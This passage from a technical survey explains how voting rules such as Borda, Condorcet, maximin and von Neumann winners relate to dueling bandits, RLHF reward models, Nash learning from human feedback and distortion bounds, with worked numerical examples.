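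The worst case for the learner is ε = (K/T)^(1/3), where the regret from searching equals the loss from not searching. The regret is then of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Under the Condorcet rule, the regret from searching is K/ε, and setting this equal to the loss of εT gives √(KT). In the example itself, a Condorcet learner has nothing to find out, because the best option only ties with the other good ones and choosing any of them adds no regret.

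Algorithms can match both rates even when the matrix changes from round to round, for example because viewers want different films on different days. The Borda benchmark is then the option with the highest total Borda score over all rounds. With 10 options and a million rounds, the proven limits on expected regret are as follows.

| | Guarantee | K = 10, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 4√(KT) + 1 | 12,650 |
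| Borda | 6 × (K log K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | 171,000 |

The units differ because one rule uses margins against the winner and the other uses Borda scores. But the Borda limit also grows faster with T, so the difference widens as learning continues.

The better Condorcet rate depends on a strong assumption. Akash and colleagues explicitly require the same option to win or tie every contest in every round, though its margins may change. The Borda guarantee needs no similar assumption. Changing preferences don't explain the high Borda regret, since the matrix in the example with good and bad halves stays fixed.

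The winner can also change over time. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, compare the learner with the current winner in each round. If there are L periods with different winners, the best possible rates are of order √(LKT) for Condorcet and L^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) for Borda. Their algorithm achieves the Borda rate, up to logarithms, without being told when or how often the winner changes. For Condorcet, the algorithm known to reach √(LKT) for any matrices with a Condorcet winner has to know the number of changes. Otherwise, the best general guarantee they list is K√(LT), which is worse by a factor of √K. The Condorcet rule keeps its advantage over long periods, but the Borda rule is easier to use when it is unclear how stable people's preferences are.

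Suk and Agarwal also show how the two kinds of regret are related. As discussed earlier, a Borda score can be calculated with rivals drawn from other distributions. If the rival is always the Condorcet winner, the shortfall in this score is exactly the Condorcet regret. This helps explain the difference in rates, because a Condorcet learner gets its most useful information from duels against the best option, which it should be choosing anyway, while a Borda learner may have to get it from duels against the worst option.

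### Two learners that play each other

The algorithm behind the √(KT) guarantee runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, each of which chooses one option per round. Each copy learns only whether its option beat the other's. Saha and Gaillard prove that the pair's regret is the average of the two copies' ordinary regrets. We can call the choices x and y and compare them with any fixed option k.

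1. Exactly one copy loses each duel, so the two together suffer one loss per round.
2. If the first copy had played k against y, it would have lost with probability P(y,k). If the second had played k against x, it would have lost with probability P(x,k).
3. The expected saving from switching to k is therefore 1 − P(x,k) − P(y,k), which equals P(k,x) + P(k,y) − 1. This is twice the regret in that round.

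Each copy faces an opponent that keeps adapting, so the bandit algorithm has to cope with rewards that change arbitrarily. Suitable algorithms already existed.

Nothing in the proof requires k to be a Condorcet winner. The guarantee therefore holds for any sequence of matrices, but without a Condorcet winner it means something else: no single option would have beaten the learner's choices by much on average. This is the standard that defines the von Neumann winner, the lottery that no option beats. Dudík and colleagues use it to define regret without assuming that a Condorcet winner exists:

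von Neumann regret = the largest value, over all options k, of the sum over rounds of [P(k,x) + P(k,y) − 1] / 2.

(They score each duel from −1 to 1, so their regret values are twice those given here.) In the second matrix, a learner that always plays A against itself accumulates 0.05 regret per round, because C beats A with probability 0.55. Drawing both options from the von Neumann winner keeps the expected regret at zero.

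Dudík and colleagues had already proposed two competing learners for this purpose, with regret of order √(KT) up to a logarithmic factor. They also let the best choice depend on information such as who the user is. The rate improves if the lottery uses only a few options. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a method with regret of order √(sT), plus a constant that depends on the matrix, where s is the number of options in the lottery. With 136 options and at most five in the lottery, as in the earlier web-search data, the main term would shrink about fivefold.

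The approach extends to tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot, where people compare whole sequences of actions. Wang, Liu and Jin show in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that existing reinforcement-learning methods can find a von Neumann winner in these tasks by finding an equilibrium of a two-player game. If people judge only the final outcome, two learners can again train independently against each other.

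### A single maximin option

Much less is known about learning the maximin winner, the option whose worst result is best. The closest work comes from research on game-playing programs. Garivier, Kaufmann and Koolen (2016), in *Maximin Action Identification*, consider a player who chooses a move, after which an opponent picks the most damaging reply. The player can test any pair of move and reply beforehand and wants to find the best move with few tests. If the options serve as both moves and replies, the best move is the maximin winner.

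Their bound adds up 1/d² over all the entries in the matrix. For each entry, d is the larger of two distances:

- from the entry to the worst entry in its row
- from that worst entry to the midpoint between the two highest maximin scores

An entry therefore needs few comparisons if it is clearly not the worst in its row, or if its row clearly loses or clearly wins. In the second matrix, the two highest scores are A's 0.45 and B's 0.40, so the midpoint is 0.425. A's result against C and B's result against A are each 0.025 from the midpoint, so each adds 1,600 to the total. The total for all entries is about 3,500, compared with 76 for finding the Borda winner of the same matrix.

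The number of comparisons needed is probably lower. Garivier and colleagues suspect that the midpoint is an artefact of their proof, and that the relevant distance is between the two leading scores. That would reduce each 1,600 to 400. Their bound also covers games in general, where P(i,j) and P(j,i) need separate tests, whereas one duel gives information about both.

Garivier and colleagues study only how to identify the maximin winner, so they don't need to define regret. A natural definition would be the average amount by which the two chosen options' maximin scores fall short of the winner's. Learning would then probably face the same problem as under Borda. The rival that beats an option most often may itself have a very low maximin score, and the learner would have to keep choosing that rival to estimate how often it wins.

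## Reward models and the Borda ranking

Developers who train chatbots on human comparisons need a function that can score any response, including ones that nobody has compared, so picking a single winner is not enough. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits this function, called a reward model, to their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. Under standard assumptions, fitting the reward model applies the Borda rule, even though nobody has to choose a voting rule.

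### Fitting the scores

A reward model gives each response i a score s(i), and the Bradley-Terry formula turns score differences into predictions. If σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the model predicts that i will beat j with probability σ(s(i) − s(j)). Each time a person prefers i to j, the loss is

−log σ(s(i) − s(j)).

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred response scores two units higher, and 2.13 if it scores two units lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss, which is equivalent to maximizing the probability of the observed choices.

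With only two responses, the fitted scores always agree with the majority. If i beats j with probability p, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(p / (1 − p)), which is positive whenever p is above 1/2. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) stresses that the two-response case is little guide to what happens with more. If A and B were the only options in the first matrix, A would lead by 0.08. But with all four options, each score has to fit three contests at once, and the best fit puts B well ahead.

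| Fit to the first matrix | Score | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | – | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.520 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.64 | – | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.693 |
| C | −0.23 | 0.43 | 0.30 | – | 0.55 | 0.427 |
| D | −0.45 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.45 | – | 0.360 |

The model predicts that A will beat B only 36% of the time, when the true figure is 52%. Yet the average of every row is exactly right. The predictions are very close to what remains of the first matrix after its cyclic part is removed, and B wins every contest in that remaining matrix.

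### The Borda theorem

Suppose the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently, choosing response j with probability q(j). If there is unlimited data and each response can have any score, the fitted scores rank the responses by their Borda scores against rivals drawn from q. Halpern, Micha and colleagues give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

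1. If we raise s(i) slightly, the average loss changes in proportion to q(i) × [the sum of q(j) × (σ(s(i) − s(j)) − P(i,j)) over all j].
2. At the minimum this must be zero for every response, so the sum of q(j) × P(i,j) equals the sum of q(j) × σ(s(i) − s(j)). The first sum is i's actual Borda score and the second is the model's prediction of it.
3. The second sum has the form f(s(i)), where f(t) is the sum of q(j) × σ(t − s(j)). The function f is the same for every response, and it always increases with t. A response therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

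If all responses are equally likely to appear in comparisons, the reward model ranks them in the usual Borda order. A response that never loses has an infinite best-fitting score, so *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on large scores. The penalty adds another increasing term to f, so the order stays the same.

The equality in step 2 goes back to Zermelo's work on tournaments. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) credits Zermelo with showing that the likelihood has a single maximum and with a simple way to find it. Start with any positive strengths, replace each player's strength π(i) with

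(i's total wins) / [the sum of N(i,j) / (π(i) + π(j)) over all opponents j],

where N(i,j) is the number of games between i and j, and repeat until the strengths settle. Each player's actual wins then equal the number that the model predicts. In a tournament where everyone plays everyone equally often, the resulting order is simply the order of total wins. *Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments*, a note in the journal *Management Science*, describes a general class of models that lead to the same order.

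Bradley and Terry, and later Lester Ford, rediscovered Zermelo's equality. According to Halpern and colleagues, these early versions assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) contains the closest earlier statement of the general theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied the theorem to RLHF.

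Their concern is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the comparison. In their example, most users of a college application chatbot come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to avoid the topic, which helps most users slightly but hurts poorer students badly.

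This problem is serious, but the Borda rule doesn't cause it. When the only options are to mention the grant or leave it out, all three rules pick the option the majority prefers, however much the minority has at stake.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution of possible scores to each response, so that disagreement shows up as a wide spread. They tested this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, without labelling which was which, and their method detected the mixture. Penalising responses with a wide spread also made the reward model much less likely to give the harmful response a higher score when the prompt was a "jailbreak", one designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

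### From scores to a trained model

A high score does not guarantee that the trained model will often give that response. RLHF also penalises the new model for moving away from the original one. At the optimum, the new probability of response i is proportional to

(i's original probability) × exp(β × s(i)),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the original model produces the four options in the first matrix equally often, B's probability rises from 25% to 43% with β = 1 and to 99.6% with β = 10. So a modest lead in score can become near-certainty. But with β = 1, if the original model almost always produced A, the new one would still usually produce A. What the Borda winner is sure to have is the largest *relative* increase.

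### The choice of rivals again

As shown earlier, A overtakes B in the first matrix once C and D make up less than one fifteenth (about 6.7%) of the rivals. In RLHF the rivals usually come from a language model. If that model often writes responses like C and D, the reward model will score B above A. Replacing it with a better model that rarely does so will put A ahead, even though the annotators' preferences are unchanged. If nearly all the sampled responses are D, the scores depend almost entirely on results against D. The order is then B, C, A, D, which puts A, the Condorcet winner, third.

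In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this effect in identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons. IPO's solution has the same form as the formula above, with the Borda score against q in place of s(i). They prove that for every matrix with a Condorcet winner, some q puts that winner first, but no single q does so for all such matrices.

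Such a q exists because, if almost every sampled rival is the Condorcet winner itself, the winner scores about 1/2 and everything else scores less. But the developer would need to know the winner, or something close to it, before choosing q. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the matrix from earlier comparisons, for example with dueling-bandit methods.

Under strong stochastic transitivity, q does not change the order of the responses, but it can change how far apart they are. Suppose a population follows the Bradley-Terry model and two good responses have true scores of 1 and 0. Against a rival with a score of 0, they win 73% and 50% of the time, a difference of 23 points. Against a poor rival with a score of −3, they win 98% and 95%, a difference of 3 points. Sampling more good rivals therefore makes IPO favour the better response more strongly. Chen and colleagues prove a general version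 of this under an extra condition on the matrix, and warn that the effect reduces the variety of responses. A reward model avoids this effect when the Bradley-Terry model is true, because it recovers the same scores whatever q is.

Developers often repeat the process, using the newly trained model to generate the next round of responses. Suppose we do this with IPO on the first matrix, starting from equal probabilities with β = 10 and treating each round's model as the "original" for the next. After one round, B has a probability of 67% and A has 18%. After two, B has 81%, A has 17%, and C and D together have 1.5%. A then gains on B and overtakes it in the tenth round. Repetition eventually favours A, the Condorcet winner, here because the options that B beats heavily disappear from the data.

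This result depends on the matrix. Chen and colleagues prove that when preferences form a cycle, large updates based on the model's own responses can make the probabilities oscillate indefinitely. Under strong transitivity, the same kind of training can collapse onto a few extreme responses. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence and show that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a more widely used relative of IPO, behaves similarly.

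A different problem arises if the developer compares some pairs more often than others. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a paper on leaderboards that rank AI models from pairwise votes, proves that the Bradley-Terry and Borda rankings match when every pair is compared equally often, and notes that they may differ otherwise. Suppose people compare A with B w times as often as any other pair in the first matrix. A's wins are then proportional to 0.52w + 1.04 and B's to 0.48w + 1.60. Both face C and D equally often, so whichever has more wins gets the higher score. The totals are equal at w = 14, and A scores higher when w is larger.

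The Bradley-Terry fit can improve on the plain share of wins because it adjusts for the strength of a response's opponents. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons against strong opponents can score higher than one that wins 70% against weak ones. The adjustment is reliable only to the extent that the model's single scale describes people's preferences.

### Near-copies of one answer

Language models tend to produce the same answer in many different wordings, and the Borda rule is sensitive to such clones. Six copies of A in the second matrix change the Borda winner from B to C, and so change which response gets the highest fitted score.

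In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Ariel Procaccia and colleagues define what it would mean to avoid this. If we add a new response that is very close to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same score, and the scores of the existing responses should barely change. More exactly, for any tolerance δ > 0 there must be a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one keeps all these differences within δ. They prove that the standard fit fails this test.

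Their remedy is to give less weight to responses in crowded areas. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison is weighted by the product of its two responses' weights. Suppose responses lie on a line from 0 to 1, with one at 0.10 and another at 0.80. Their weights are 0.45 and 0.55. If we add a near-copy of the first at 0.12, the original gets 0.11 and the copy gets 0.35, for a total of 0.46, while the response at 0.80 gets 0.54, so the balance hardly changes.

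By the Borda theorem, weighting the comparisons has the same effect as changing q, so this is a version of the earlier remedy for clones under the Borda rule.

The guarantee requires people's preferences to change only gradually between nearby responses. This may not hold if the distance measure puts "take this medicine with food" next to "do not take this medicine with food". Somebody also has to choose the measure and decide what counts as the whole space. Procaccia and colleagues add that stable scores aren't always desirable, because if the original responses are a poor sample, adding more responses can provide useful information, even when some are similar.

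### One label per pair

RLHF works well even though the Borda rule can reject a Condorcet winner. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that this is because developers usually pay for only one label per pair, since a second would double the cost. Every entry in the observed matrix is then 0 or 1, and the Borda and Copeland rules agree on such a matrix. They prove that if one response beats all the others in these labels, the reward model gives it the highest score.

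The theorem is correct, but it concerns the winner among the sampled labels, which may not be the winner in the population. Suppose a different randomly chosen person labels each pair in the first matrix.

| Response | Chance of winning all three of its labels |
|---|---|
| A | 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.14 |
| B | 0.48 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.31 |
| C | 0.48 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.06 |
| D | 0.48 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.04 |

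B is more than twice as likely as A to be the Condorcet winner of the labels. In the remaining 45% of cases, no response wins all its contests, and two or three tie for the highest score. On average, A wins 1.56 contests and B wins 2.08, three times their Borda scores. A real reward model learns from many similar prompts at once, and averaging over them recovers the Borda order.

The result is different if one person labels every pair for a prompt. In OpenAI's 2022 work on training models to follow instructions, which Xiao and colleagues quote, each annotator ranked between four and nine responses. The labels for a prompt then reproduce one person's ranking, so that person's favourite gets the highest score. In the electorate behind the first matrix, that favourite would be A 52% of the time, B 28% and D 20%. The reward model favours A more often here, but for each prompt it applies random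 dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen person's favourite wins, rather than majority rule. Averaging over many such prompts again gives the Borda ranking.

So having one label per pair doesn't explain RLHF's success. A simpler explanation is that people largely agree about many of the tasks, and when they do, the choice of rule rarely matters. Xiao and colleagues describe the Condorcet property as largely a by-product of the cost of labels, and recommend a different method when developers collect several labels per pair.

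### Majority-voted labels

Their method takes a majority vote on each pair and trains the reward model on the resulting labels, one per pair. This rounds every entry of the matrix to 0 or 1 before the fit, so the Borda ranking becomes the Copeland ranking, as explained earlier. In the first matrix, A now gets the highest score instead of B.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take majority votes before training, to remove what they regard as noise. This also changes the voting rule, because it discards the size of each majority.

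A small panel will often get close contests wrong. With three labels per pair in the first matrix, A has about a 15% chance of winning all its majority votes, hardly better than with one label. B's chance rises from 31% to 38% because its wins over C and D become more reliable, while its contest with A stays nearly even. As calculated earlier, even 100 labels per pair would identify A in only about 24% of samples. The Copeland result concerns the majorities of the whole population, and few developers collect enough labels to determine them when opinion is nearly even.

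An and colleagues try to implement the Copeland rule with a new loss, without grouping the labels first. With this loss, the benefit of ranking a pair correctly levels off as the gap in scores grows, and a separate penalty keeps the gaps finite. They prove that the loss orders each pair correctly when that pair is considered alone, but the ordinary loss does this too.

With several responses, their loss still weights each pair by its margin, so minimising it doesn't generally give the Copeland ranking. If we compare all pairs equally often and make the penalty very small, minimising the loss gives Kemeny's ranking. If we make the penalty very large, the result approaches the Borda ranking. In the second matrix, the loss with a very small penalty therefore puts A first, whereas the Copeland rule leaves A, B and C tied.

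### When responses cannot have independent scores

In practice, a reward model is a neural network that computes every score from the same parameters, so changing the score of one response also changes others. The shared parameters let it score responses that nobody has compared, but they break the Borda theorem's assumption that each score can be set freely. As a result, a response that everyone prefers to another can even get the lower score, which violates unanimity and never happens under the Borda rule itself.

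*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear reward models, which compute each response's reward as a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. In a two-feature adaptation of the paper's counterexample, 60% of annotators want as much as possible of both features, and the other 40% want as little as possible of the first and don't care about the second. There are three responses, a, b and c, and a near-copy of each.

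| Response | Features | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copy of c | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

The near-copies of a and b have 0.01 less of the first feature. Everyone prefers the near-copy of c to c, but the copy gets a lower reward than c. The best fit puts a weight of 0.26 on the first feature and only 0.02 on the second, because those weights suit the many comparisons between a, b, c and their copies. The features of c and its copy differ so little that the comparison between them has almost no influence on the fit.

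The fit also reverses the majority's order of c and its copy, even though a linear reward could exactly reproduce the 60% majority's ranking of all six responses. Ge and colleagues prove that both failures can occur with a wide range of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss.

Reversing a unanimous preference between two nearly identical responses would do little harm, and large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous anyway. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) argue that such reversals matter more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response could then be worse than another on every principle and still get a higher reward.

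They explain that the fit fails because the size of the weights is limited, so it prioritizes the comparisons that reduce the loss most. If the weights must have a total length of 1, the fit can get even a single annotator's preferences wrong. Suppose the annotator values the first feature at 0.1 and the second at 1, and compares a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The values are 0.1, 0 and 0.009, so the annotator prefers c to b. But a differs from both by about one unit of the first feature, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on that feature. This gives c a reward of about −0.01, below b's. Disagreement among annotators limits the size of the weights in a similar way, even without an explicit rule.

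More flexible reward models can still have this problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomials of any fixed degree d, unanimity can fail with three voters and d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. These are existence proofs, so they do not show how often large reward models make such mistakes.

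*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* argues that richer features can increase a reward model's excess loss. It splits this loss into two parts. One part comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The other comes from preferences that no single score can fit, such as cycles, and it can grow as the model distinguishes more responses. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

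The split is useful, but it doesn't show that richer features are harmful in themselves. Suppose three responses beat one another in a cycle with probability 2/3 each. If the features don't distinguish the first response from the third, the whole excess loss of 0.057 per comparison falls in the first part. If they distinguish all three, the same 0.057 falls in the second part. With unlimited data and a free choice of scores for each distinct set of features, more detailed features can never increase the best achievable loss, because the model can always give two responses the same score. If an intermediate level of detail gives the lowest loss, the cause must be limited data or limits on the fitting.

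Changing the rule can restore unanimity. Training a linear model on majority preferences can make it reproduce the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can do so. But Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only majority preferences must sometimes overrule a unanimous one. They therefore propose a rule that imposes unanimity directly. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the most pairwise wins among those that some linear reward could still put there without violating unanimity. This rule respects unanimous preferences and also reproduces the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can, but it requires a series of feasibility checks instead of the usual training.

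Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training and change the data. Suppose the differences between the compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. For a linear model with the Bradley-Terry loss, the reason this restores unanimity is short:

1. The loss for a gap x between the preferred response and the other equals log(2 cosh(x/2)) − x/2.
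2. Averaged over all directions, the first term depends only on the overall size of the model's weights. The second depends on how well the weights line up with each annotator's own.
3. The best direction is therefore the average of the annotators' directions, with each annotator counting equally. If every annotator prefers i to j, so does this average.

A majority can still lose on some pairs. If two annotators share one direction and a third has another, the average lies between the two directions, so it will rank some pairs the way the third annotator does. Because language models work with thousands of features, no developer could collect comparisons in every direction. Hollender and Kraiczy present the result as a reason to study how developers select and weight comparisons.

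## Training language models toward a maximin policy

A reward model cannot represent a cycle, and it does not always give a Condorcet winner the highest score. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, does not use scores. It trains a language model so that, on average, people prefer its responses to any other model's at least half the time.

### The objective and the penalty

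A policy π is a model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Let P(π, π′) be the probability that a response drawn from π beats one drawn from π′. NLHF looks for the policy that maximises

the smallest P(π, π′) over all rival policies π′.

For one prompt and a finite set of responses, the maximin policy is the von Neumann winner, so a model trained this way on the first matrix would always answer A.

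In practice, developers also penalise both players for moving away from the starting model π₀. As Halpern and colleagues set out, the players then compete over

P(π, π′) − τ × KL(π, π₀) + τ × KL(π′, π₀),

where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium, and both players use the same policy in it. The probability of response i is then proportional to

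π₀(i) × exp(P(i, π) / τ).

This has the same form as the RLHF solution, but i's win rate against the trained model itself replaces its score.

The penalty can change which response the trained model picks most often. Suppose the starting model gives the four options in the first matrix equal probabilities. With τ = 0.1, the trained model picks B 48% of the time and A 38%, because C and D keep some probability and B beats them heavily. With τ = 0.01, the model almost never picks C or D, and it picks A 86% of the time. A strong penalty therefore pulls the result towards the Borda winner, where Borda scores are measured against the starting model's responses.

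### One model playing itself

The obvious way to solve such a game is to train two models against each other, but this takes twice the memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues proved in 2024 that one model is enough:

1. Start two identical copies with the same learning rule.
2. Each copy faces the same opponent, so each learns the same thing about how often any response wins.
3. The copies therefore make the same update and stay identical, and one of them is redundant.

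The method samples several attempts from the current model and has a person or a preference model compare every pair. Each attempt's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Ordinary reinforcement learning then updates the model to increase this reward.

The experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models. When a single reward explained the preferences, self-play needed fewer samples than training with a reward model. The two methods did about equally well when some comparisons were randomly flipped. When the experiments combined groups whose preferences formed a cycle, self-play consistently found the von Neumann winner, while the reward-model method always settled on a single behaviour.

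Later methods for language models, such as the repeated IPO training described earlier, use a similar update. In each round, they multiply a response's probability by exp(step size × its win rate against the current model). The convergence guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds. The latest policy may keep circling if preferences form a cycle, so a developer who deploys only the last policy does not automatically get the guarantee.

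Direct comparisons with RLHF favour NLHF, at least on a small scale. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters with each method, using preferences estimated from 11,826 dialogues that people had rated. The NLHF model's responses won 60.7% of comparisons with the RLHF model's. Human judges might have found a smaller difference, because the winners were determined by the same estimated preferences that NLHF trains a model to satisfy in such comparisons.

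Cost is a more practical objection. A reward model needs 64 evaluations to score 64 responses, but a model that reads two responses together needs 2,016 to compare every pair. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, avoid most of this cost by splitting the log-odds of i over j into two parts:

r(i) − r(j) + c(i,j).

The first part is an ordinary difference in scores. The second can represent cycles, and a simple formula computes it from a short list of numbers for each response. The expensive network therefore reads each response only once. (This resembles the earlier split of the first matrix into scores and a cyclic part, though here it applies to log-odds.)

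Huang and colleagues used preference models of this kind to train the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B-it by self-play. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges responses, rose from 38.4% to 52.2%. Self-play with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which cannot represent cycles, reached 48.8%, so most of the improvement came from something other than modelling cycles. The remaining 3.4 points can't all be attributed to modelling cycles, because the better run also changed the weights of the two parts during training.

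### The worst-case loss of average utility

The matrix does not determine which response has the highest average utility, so any rule that relies on it can miss the best one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* measures this shortfall by a rule's distortion, which is the highest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of what the rule picks. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always achieves the best average utility, and 2 means that it can lose up to half of it.

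The analysis assumes that each person values every response between 0 and 1, and picks i over j with probability

σ(η × (u(i) − u(j))),

where u is that person's utility and η, the sharpness of people's choices, is the same for everyone. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and looks at one prompt at a time, so it leaves out errors in generalising between prompts.

The von Neumann winner's distortion is then exactly

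D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. For the Borda winner, the proven upper limit is D², which grows like η². Its true distortion is always greater than D and grows at least in proportion to η.

| Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | η | Von Neumann winner | Borda winner, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
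| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The proof for the von Neumann winner uses s = σ(η) − 1/2, the margin by which a person favours a response worth 1 over one worth 0. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is η/4, and it flattens as the gap in utility grows. So each person's margin of i over j is at most (η/4) × u(i) − s × u(j).

1. The von Neumann winner gets at least half against every response, including the one with the highest average utility. Its average margin against that response is therefore at least zero.
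2. Averaging the inequality over everyone gives 0 ≤ (η/4) × (the von Neumann winner's average utility) − s × (the best average utility).
3. The best average utility is therefore at most (η/4)/s times the von Neumann winner's, and (η/4)/s equals D.

The Borda winner has no such guarantee against the best response. We only know how it does against a random rival, so the proof has to use the inequality twice, and D becomes D².

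No rule can improve on D if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose η = 4.6 and there are many responses. About 2.3% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.7% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones, so every entry in the matrix is 0.50 and no rule can distinguish a from the other responses. Yet a's average utility is 0.023, which is 2.34 times the average of 0.0098 for each of the others.

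If each person makes several comparisons, a rule could in principle find option a by using the links between that person's answers. In that case, the paper's limit applies only to rules that give a Condorcet loser little or no probability, including Borda and the von Neumann winner.

The worst case in this example is unusual, because nearly everyone is almost indifferent and a tiny minority cares a hundred times as much. The theorem gives a good reason to prefer the von Neumann winner if we know nothing about the population, but it doesn't show that the Borda winner is usually worse. In the first matrix, for example, the Borda winner can have the higher average utility.

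The difference between the methods is larger when training must stay close to the starting model. NLHF's guarantee still holds relative to the best policy that is equally close, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. Suppose η = 10 and 1 person in 5,000 values response b at 1 and everything else at 0. Everybody else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. If 99.999% of the sampled rivals are c, the scores depend almost entirely on how often each response beats c. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b's few supporters raise its score slightly above a's. If the starting model almost never writes c, the choice is effectively between a and b. RLHF picks b, although a's average utility is 500 times higher. NLHF picks a, which beats b with probability 0.73.

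The comparisons in this example come from a very different distribution than the starting model's responses. In practice the two often roughly match, and how badly RLHF can do when they match is still an open question.

Measured losses are much smaller than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. They also ran a version with ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which a language model produced while playing different personas. With η = 4, the worst-case limit for a whole population is 2.07. In the group of users that NLHF served worst, its distortion was 1.27 for the coffees and 1.32 for the answers. These results suggest that typical losses are moderate, though two small sets of options are limited evidence.

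### Near-copies

The von Neumann winner is robust to exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-copy can change it, however close the copy is. Suppose A and B tie, and a model gives each of them half the probability. If we add a near-copy of B that ties with B and beats A with probability 0.501, A's probability drops to zero.

This problem is less serious than the one clones cause for Borda. If the original von Neumann winner is unique, close enough copies can shift probability within a group of near-identical responses, but they hardly change the group's total. Users would see a different wording of the same answer. How close the copies must be depends on the margins. In the first matrix, A beats C by only 0.02, so a reworded C that did slightly better could beat A with 0.51. If it otherwise did as well as C, this would create a cycle, but A would still get 91% of the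 probability.

### A leader and a follower

Randomising between answers is awkward for users who want the same answer each time they ask the same question. Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with one in which the players take turns. A "Leader" gives a response, and a "Follower" sees it and tries to give a better one. The Leader trains to do as well as possible against the Follower's reply.

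Without penalties, the Follower's best reply is the response that beats the Leader's by the largest margin. The Leader should therefore choose the response whose worst pairwise result is best, which is the deterministic maximin winner. In the second matrix, the Leader picks A and the Follower replies with C. In the third, the Leader picks D, the Condorcet loser, so this method has the maximin rule's best-known flaw. This does less harm if users also see the Follower's reply, because A, B and C all beat D.

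The Follower is useful when a user rejects the first answer. Suppose three equal groups have preferences that form a cycle, and each user keeps asking until their favourite appears. With independent draws from the von Neumann winner, 56% of users have seen their favourite after two answers and 70% after three. With a Leader and a Follower, 67% have seen it after two and 100% after three, because each reply moves one step around the cycle. But a model that drew at random without repeating itself would do equally well here, so the example doesn't show that the game is necessary.

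The experiments are more convincing. In the half-billion-parameter test, the Leader's answers tied with the NLHF model's, and the Follower's revisions beat them 59.4% of the time. The Follower has the advantage of a second attempt, so Pásztor and colleagues also asked the NLHF model to improve its own answers, but its revisions won only 49.3% of comparisons with the originals. When the Follower revised the same model's answers, the revisions won 60.0%. A second attempt therefore helped only when the model had been trained to revise.

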